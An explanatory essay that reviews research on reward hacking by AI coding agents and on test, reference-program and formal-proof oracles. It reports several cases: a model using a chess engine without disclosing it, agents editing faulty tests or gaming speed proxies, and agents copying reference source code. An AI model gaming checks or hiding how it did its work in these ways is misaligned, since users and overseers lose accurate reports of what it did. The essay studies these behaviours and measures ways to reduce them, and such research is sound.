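A small chess experiment shows how much a few words in a prompt can matter. Dean Valentine had found that OpenAI's Astra used a chess engine, a strong chess-playing program, when the prompt said it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess". Minh Hoang repeated the test in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026). Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed doing so in its final answers.

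Minh Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition requiring the judgements and decisions to come from the model's own thinking. The definition didn't mention engines or forbid tools. Astra used the engine in none of five games and lost them all. In another version, he left out the definition and replaced "ability" with "own reasoning". Astra used the engine in one of ten games.

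He argues that an agent trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, so the original result doesn't show that Astra knowingly broke a rule. The effect of the change in wording supports this, because a model determined to win by any means should have kept using the engine when only a win scored points. But the definition may also have made Astra more cautious by suggesting that the evaluator cared how it played. And if Astra thought the engine was a legitimate tool, it is odd that Astra never mentioned using it.

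The size of the effect is uncertain. Zero engine uses in five games is consistent with a true rate as high as 45%. The shorter wording also came from a search through 41 prompts, though Minh Hoang ran ten new games to check it. Another definition, "Your own knowledge", still led to engine use in three of ten games.

In a reply, Brendan Long objects that users can't try every wording and keep the one that worked. They need to know in advance that the agent will do what they mean. An ambiguous instruction or software specification can therefore make an agent less blameworthy without making it more useful.

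### Accepting work or reporting a bad test

If agents aim at a passing grade, their behaviour should also depend on what they think will earn acceptance. Vaid tested this with programming problems that each included a faulty test, which an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating. GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated in 4 of 68 cases when they had an empty record of teammates' work and no statement about acceptance. When agents working alone read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

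One sentence raised the rate from 6% to 44%, which fits reward-seeking well. The agents may instead have taken the sentence as permission to ignore the rule, in which case the instructions were partly at fault. But models still differ under the same prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

Agents might also cheat because they have no better way to deal with a bad test. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers. Some agents had a tool for reporting bad tests, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both.

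| Added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

The tool and policy together removed most of the cheating, and six of the eight models stopped completely. The agents understood what was wrong with the tests, since 153 of their 154 reports identified the actual defect. Cheating on ImpossibleBench similarly fell when agents could flag a task for a human. Gomez also found that cheating was close to zero on similar problems with correct tests, so the faulty tests were an important cause.

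But the agents solved about as many problems as before. By a measure that corrected for the faulty tests, they solved 50.6% with no intervention and 52.5% with both the tool and the policy, a difference well within chance. Reducing cheating can make an agent's reports more trustworthy without making its programs more correct. In 70 of the 193 runs that counted as reward hacking, across the conditions with and without the tool and policy, the agent had edited a test but submitted a correct solution.

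Nine problems are too few to estimate the effect precisely. The prompt that introduced the tool also included the advice that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", which may account for part of the benefit.

### Longer search

If agents fail because they stop too early, the gap between their test scores and their real performance should shrink as they keep working. If they fail because they are working towards weak tests, the gap should widen, with scores improving faster than the programs.

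An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, in an appendix to *SpecBench*, measured this on optimisation tasks. Three models tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in AI training. At each step, the agent changed the code and saw a proxy score, which measured how fast the kernel ran by itself. The researchers separately measured how fast a whole model trained with the new kernel, which is what users would care about.

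The gap between success on the proxy and success on the real measure grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The models didn't change during the search, so new training can't explain the increase. The search kept building on versions with good proxy scores, much as GenProg kept edits that passed its tests. This favours test design as the explanation, together with the pressure a long search puts on any imperfect test.

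But the result doesn't show that the agents increasingly cheated. Zhao and colleagues label an optimisation reward hacking if it improves the proxy but not the real measure. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of training time and an agent makes it twice as fast without cheating. Training then takes 1% less time, which normal variation between runs could easily hide. The gap can also grow because more tasks show some improvement on the proxy as the search continues.

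### Asking the agent to review itself

If all that is missing is a reviewer, the agent might be able to review itself. Zhao and colleagues had the model examine the history of its changes and scores and judge whether it was exploiting the proxy. If it judged that it was, its later prompts included a warning. They tried this on the kernels and on ten ALE-Bench tasks, which involve problems such as scheduling and packing. For the ALE-Bench tasks, the proxy was a small set of test cases and the real measure was the full hidden set.

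| When the model reviewed its work | Hacking rate on kernels | Hacking rate on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the best proxy score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing every improvement helped on the kernels but made things worse on ALE-Bench. There is no obvious reason why reviewing a random 15% of steps should help on the kernels when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't, so chance may explain some of these differences. With only ten ALE-Bench tasks, a few unusual ones could also greatly affect the rates.

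Prasad and colleagues found no benefit from self-review either. When agents had to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it, they still cheated in 40 of 71 runs, compared with 35 of 63 without the assessment.

These results suggest that agents need more than a prompt to look again. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better when it received outside test results showing that its service had failed, which was new information. An agent reviewing its own work has to find the failure itself, and may repeat the misunderstanding that caused it. However, the studies used different models and tasks, so a direct comparison would require testing the same agents on the same programs, with either self-review or outside test results.

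## Judging code against the specification itself: reference programs and proofs

If weak tests cause most false passes, a much stronger oracle should prevent most of them. Researchers have tried three kinds of oracle: a working program whose behaviour the agent must copy, a published standard, and a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

### Copying a program by running it

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a compiled program that it can run but not read, and the program's documentation. The agent must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The agent has no internet access and never sees the tests.

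Another agent writes those tests. It can read the original source code, and it creates tests by running the original program on many inputs and using the results. It measures which lines of the source the tests have run and adds tests for the rest. An automatic check flags tests that would accept almost anything, and the agent revises them. Yang and colleagues then discard any test that the original program doesn't pass reliably or that a dummy program passes. The median task has 770 tests. On a sample of 100 tasks, the tests ran 79.7% of the original's lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests.

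When the benchmark came out in May 2026, none of nine models fully reproduced any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

These agents could run the original program on any input, but some of them hardly did. GPT-5.4 issued a median of only 17 commands per task. Across all nine models, agents chose to submit in 98.1% of runs, so they rarely ran out of time. Weak tests can't fully explain these failures, because the agents could have compared their programs with the original on thousands more inputs.

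The agents still had to think of the right inputs, which seems to be the harder part of the job. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) used newer GPT-5.6 models on the same benchmark and let a lead agent hand work to helpers. When the helpers only explored the original program and planned, teams scored as well as when helpers also wrote and checked code, and cost half as much. Cheap models were useful as planners, but when they wrote the code, the team did worse than the lead agent alone. So writing the program still took ability, even though the main bottleneck was finding out what it should do.

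### What a reference program settles

A reference program removes the oracle problem because it supplies the expected result for any input. But someone still has to choose the inputs for grading. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a program may pass the tests and still differ from the original on other inputs. To check for this, graders can easily generate new inputs after the agent submits its work.

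They also say that a program that fails is definitely incorrect, which is true only if everything the original program does counts as required, including its bugs. If the original contradicts its own documentation, an agent that follows the documentation can fail.

Agents can also cheat by copying the reference program's source code. In a separate experiment where agents had internet access, Yang and colleagues had nine AI judges look for cheating. The judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the four models, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code. Copying breaks the rules, but a faithful copy behaves exactly as the original does, so it is not a false pass. An oracle that only compares behaviour can't detect this kind of reward hacking.

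The company Vetto audited the released tasks and found enough problems to build its own set. *ProgramBench Vetted* contains 50 tasks created through a new process, rather than corrected versions of the original 200. Five models search for behaviour to test in up to 15 separate runs, and a later stage removes redundant tests. Other agents try to cheat, check the agent's workspace for leaks and repair faults, and people make the final decisions.

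Removing repeated tests mainly makes partial scores more accurate. If 55 of 100 tests check one feature out of ten, an agent can score 55% by getting only that feature right. But repeated tests don't change whether a program passes every test, so the attempts to cheat matter more for false passes.

### Building from a published standard

A standard has an advantage over a reference program because it can separate what an implementation must do from what its developers may decide. In *SWE-AGI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build 22 systems from standards and other reference documents, including a decoder for zip files and a parser for C, the part of a compiler that works out a program's structure. Each system takes 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code. The agents wrote in MoonBit, a new language with few existing programs to copy.

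The agent receives the documents, a list of acceptance criteria, 10% of the tests, and declarations of the functions it must provide. The declarations prevent the kind of failure that Pylint's unstated function name caused. The tests also include malformed inputs, which the tests for Anthropic's C compiler lacked. After each submission, the agent learns whether it passed the hidden tests, and it can try again if it didn't.

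GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 17, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 10. All four solved the six easiest tasks and did worse on the larger ones. Kimi K2.5, which attempted only the easy tasks, passed 92% of the tests but completed two of the six systems.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15 of the 22 systems specified by standards in one benchmark and none of the 200 programs in ProgramBench. Written requirements may have helped in the first benchmark, but so may repeated submissions, and the tasks and harnesses also differed.

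Zhang and colleagues had people check that the expected results agree with the specifications, which should reduce false fails. But the oracle is still a finite set of tests, and an agent can keep submitting until it passes, so the 19 successes could include false passes.

### A sorting function in two lines

A formal specification states requirements in logic, precisely enough for a computer to check a proof that a program meets them. For the function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, a first attempt might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The specification must also require that the output contain every number in the input and no others.

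| Output for the input 6, 8, 1 | Ascending, without repeats | No number lost | No number added |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 6, 8, 9 | yes | yes | no |
| 8, 1, 6 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 6, 8 | yes | yes | yes |

If *f* is the function and *x* is any list of whole numbers, two lines cover all three requirements:

```
for all positions i < j in f(x):   f(x)[i] < f(x)[j]
for all numbers n:   n is in f(x) if and only if n is in x
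```

The first line also rules out repeats, since a number can't be smaller than itself. Together, the lines allow only one output for each input, because a set of numbers has only one ascending order.

Now suppose a program starts with an empty result and inserts the input's numbers one at a time, each in its proper place, skipping any that are already there. The proof has two parts:

- Before the first insertion, the program has read no numbers and the result is empty, so both lines hold for the numbers read so far.
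- If both lines hold at some point, inserting the next number in its proper place keeps the result in order and adds only that number, so both lines still hold.

They therefore hold after any number of insertions, and so for lists of any length. A proof checker such as Lean, which is also a programming language, confirms that every step of the proof follows from fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on whether the proof's writer was careful or only trying to get a good grade. The program with stored answers returns an empty list for 9, 2, so nobody can prove that it meets this specification.

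Even this specification leaves out the original description's requirement that the function raise an error when the input isn't a list. In Lean, the function's declared type rules out other inputs, but a specification for a Python version would need a third line for this requirement. Neither specification limits how long the program may take.

### The case for requiring proofs

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that benchmarks should require agents to submit such proofs. They point out that finite tests can't cover an infinite set of inputs, and that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. A proof avoids the second problem because it only has to deal with one program. To prove that the sorting program stops, it is enough to show that the list of numbers still to insert gets shorter at every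 step.

The trial used 342 small programming tasks from two Lean benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote a function for every task. If the function passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those failed, it had up to 50 more to prove the function wrong.

| Outcome | Verina, Claude | Verina, GPT | VeriBench, Claude | VeriBench, GPT |
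|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed, then proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed, then proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed, with no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

Of the 382 functions that passed their tests, the models proved 66 (17%) correct and none incorrect. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the other 316 are probably correct too, and they present the result as a measure of how much evidence is missing.

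The trial therefore found no confirmed false passes that a better oracle could have removed. If the benchmark had required proofs, it would have rejected 83% of the functions that passed, most of them probably correct. Unless it has a bug, a proof checker can't accept a program that violates the formal specification, but it rejects correct programs when nobody can find a proof. Better provers would reduce that problem, and both models are now old.

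Amrollahi and colleagues also wrote formal specifications for six old bugs in SWE-bench projects, chosen from about 20 attempts. In each case, the project's tests had accepted the faulty code, but the formal specification rejected it and accepted the fix.

One of the bugs was in a SymPy function that lists derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the original, so given the list 1, 0, it accepted 1, 0 as a derangement even though neither number had moved. The formal specification requires every accepted candidate to differ from the original at every position.

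A function that rejects all candidates would also satisfy that specification, much as a function that returns an empty list satisfied the first attempt at specifying sorting. Amrollahi and colleagues allowed this deliberately, since each specification targets only one bug.

The six examples show that short specifications, with a median of 28 lines, can describe real bugs. They are weaker evidence that specifications would have caught the bugs in advance, because the researchers already had the bug reports and fixes. With the same knowledge, anyone could have added a test for the list 1, 0. The proofs are also about simplified Lean versions of the Python code. In one Lean version, the faulty function returns a single row of numbers, while the real one returned two.

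Still, someone writing the derangement specification before the bug appeared would not have needed to guess that unsorted lists cause trouble. The requirement is the same for every list, so the proof would have failed even without that guess.

### Checking the specification too

Benchmarks that require proofs differ in who writes the specification. In Vericoding, the model receives a formal specification and must write code and a proof that the code meets it. If the specification is wrong or incomplete, code that has been proved to meet it can still be wrong.

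CLEVER also tests whether the model can write the specification. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that the model's specification must be equivalent to a reference one, so the existence of a proof isn't enough. Suppose the model's specification for the sorting function requires only ascending order. Given the input 6, 8, 1, it allows the empty list as output, which the reference specification forbids. The two specifications aren't equivalent, so the model can't prove that they are, and it fails even if its program provably meets its own specification.

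Comparing a model's specification with a reference specification is a good way to catch a model that misreads the description or makes its own job too easy. According to ScienceToStartup's summary of one study, Claude Code had high success rates on CLEVER, both in writing specifications and in verifying whole programs. But the check needs a correct reference specification, which most software projects don't have.

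### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proof is also no longer limited to small exercises. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. An earlier project to verify seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

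*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs about small test programs that pass data to a library. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs show, for example, that no input up to a set size can make a test program crash with a memory error. Testing could never establish this, because there are about 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes.

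The proofs cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common in servers and PCs than x86. They don't cover longer inputs or parts of a library that the test programs never use. Most importantly, they don't show that a library gives the right answers. A sorting library that always returned an empty list would never crash, so it could satisfy the same property.

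That is probably one reason the project could cover so many libraries. "Does not crash with a memory error" means much the same for a library that reads images as for one that reads fonts, so nobody had to write down what each library should do. Proving that each library does what it should would require a separate specification for every one.

Work on other processors has begun. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a proof that covers, from start to finish, a 64-bit x86 program running on Linux. Leip's company, Zellic, believes this is the first published proof of its kind.

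### Where the gap goes

The main objection to relying on proofs is that the formal specification may itself differ from what people wanted. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into Lean. A few short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. They agree that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run can't establish that the code is correct. As proofs get easier to produce, they say, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing what to model.

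An old bug in Java shows how a formal model can go wrong. To search a sorted list, Java's library found the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum. Java's ordinary whole numbers stop at about 2.1 billion, so if the positions are 1.5 billion and 2 billion, the sum wraps round to a negative number. Nobody noticed for nearly a decade because the tests never used long enough lists. Amrollahi and colleagues say a specification would catch this bug, but it would do so only if the formal model included Java's limit on whole numbers. The line is correct in ordinary arithmetic, so a proof that ignored the limit would miss the bug.

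The software underneath a verified program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random testing of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The testing exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. Proofs about compiled code, like those for the 123 libraries, remove the need to trust a compiler, but people still have to trust the models of the processor and the operating system, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

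Amrollahi and colleagues reply that reviewing a specification is easier than reviewing tests. Reviewers may disagree about whether a specification captures what people want, but its literal meaning is fixed. When they review tests, they have to infer the intended rule from examples. A specification can also be far shorter than the code. For a compression library with thousands of lines, a single line can require that decompressing a compressed file give back the original.

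That line is easy to read, but a "compressor" that returns every file unchanged also satisfies it. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues found in their study of Python programmers that short statements can be hard to judge. Experts in formal logic might do better, and Amrollahi and colleagues want experts to review each benchmark's specifications once, before anyone uses them. Reviewers could also check whether a specification rejects deliberately wrong programs, such as one that returns an empty list. This would again rely on finite tests, but they would be checking two lines instead of a whole program.

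The reply is strongest when a result is easy to describe and hard to compute. It is much weaker for something like the Markdown table of contents, where the required spacing is mostly a matter of choice and a full specification might be about as long as the code. Keles makes a similar point about user interfaces, which he thinks have no single definition of correctness.

Even though C has a detailed standard, a C compiler could be proved correct against an incomplete specification. A natural requirement is that whenever the compiler translates a valid program, the result must behave as the standard requires. A compiler could provably meet this and still accept `float x = "hello";`, because the requirement doesn't cover invalid programs. If Anthropic's agents had been required to prove that their compiler met this requirement, they would have discovered the mistranslations that random testing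 later found. The missing error checks would still have gone unnoticed unless somebody had thought to require them.
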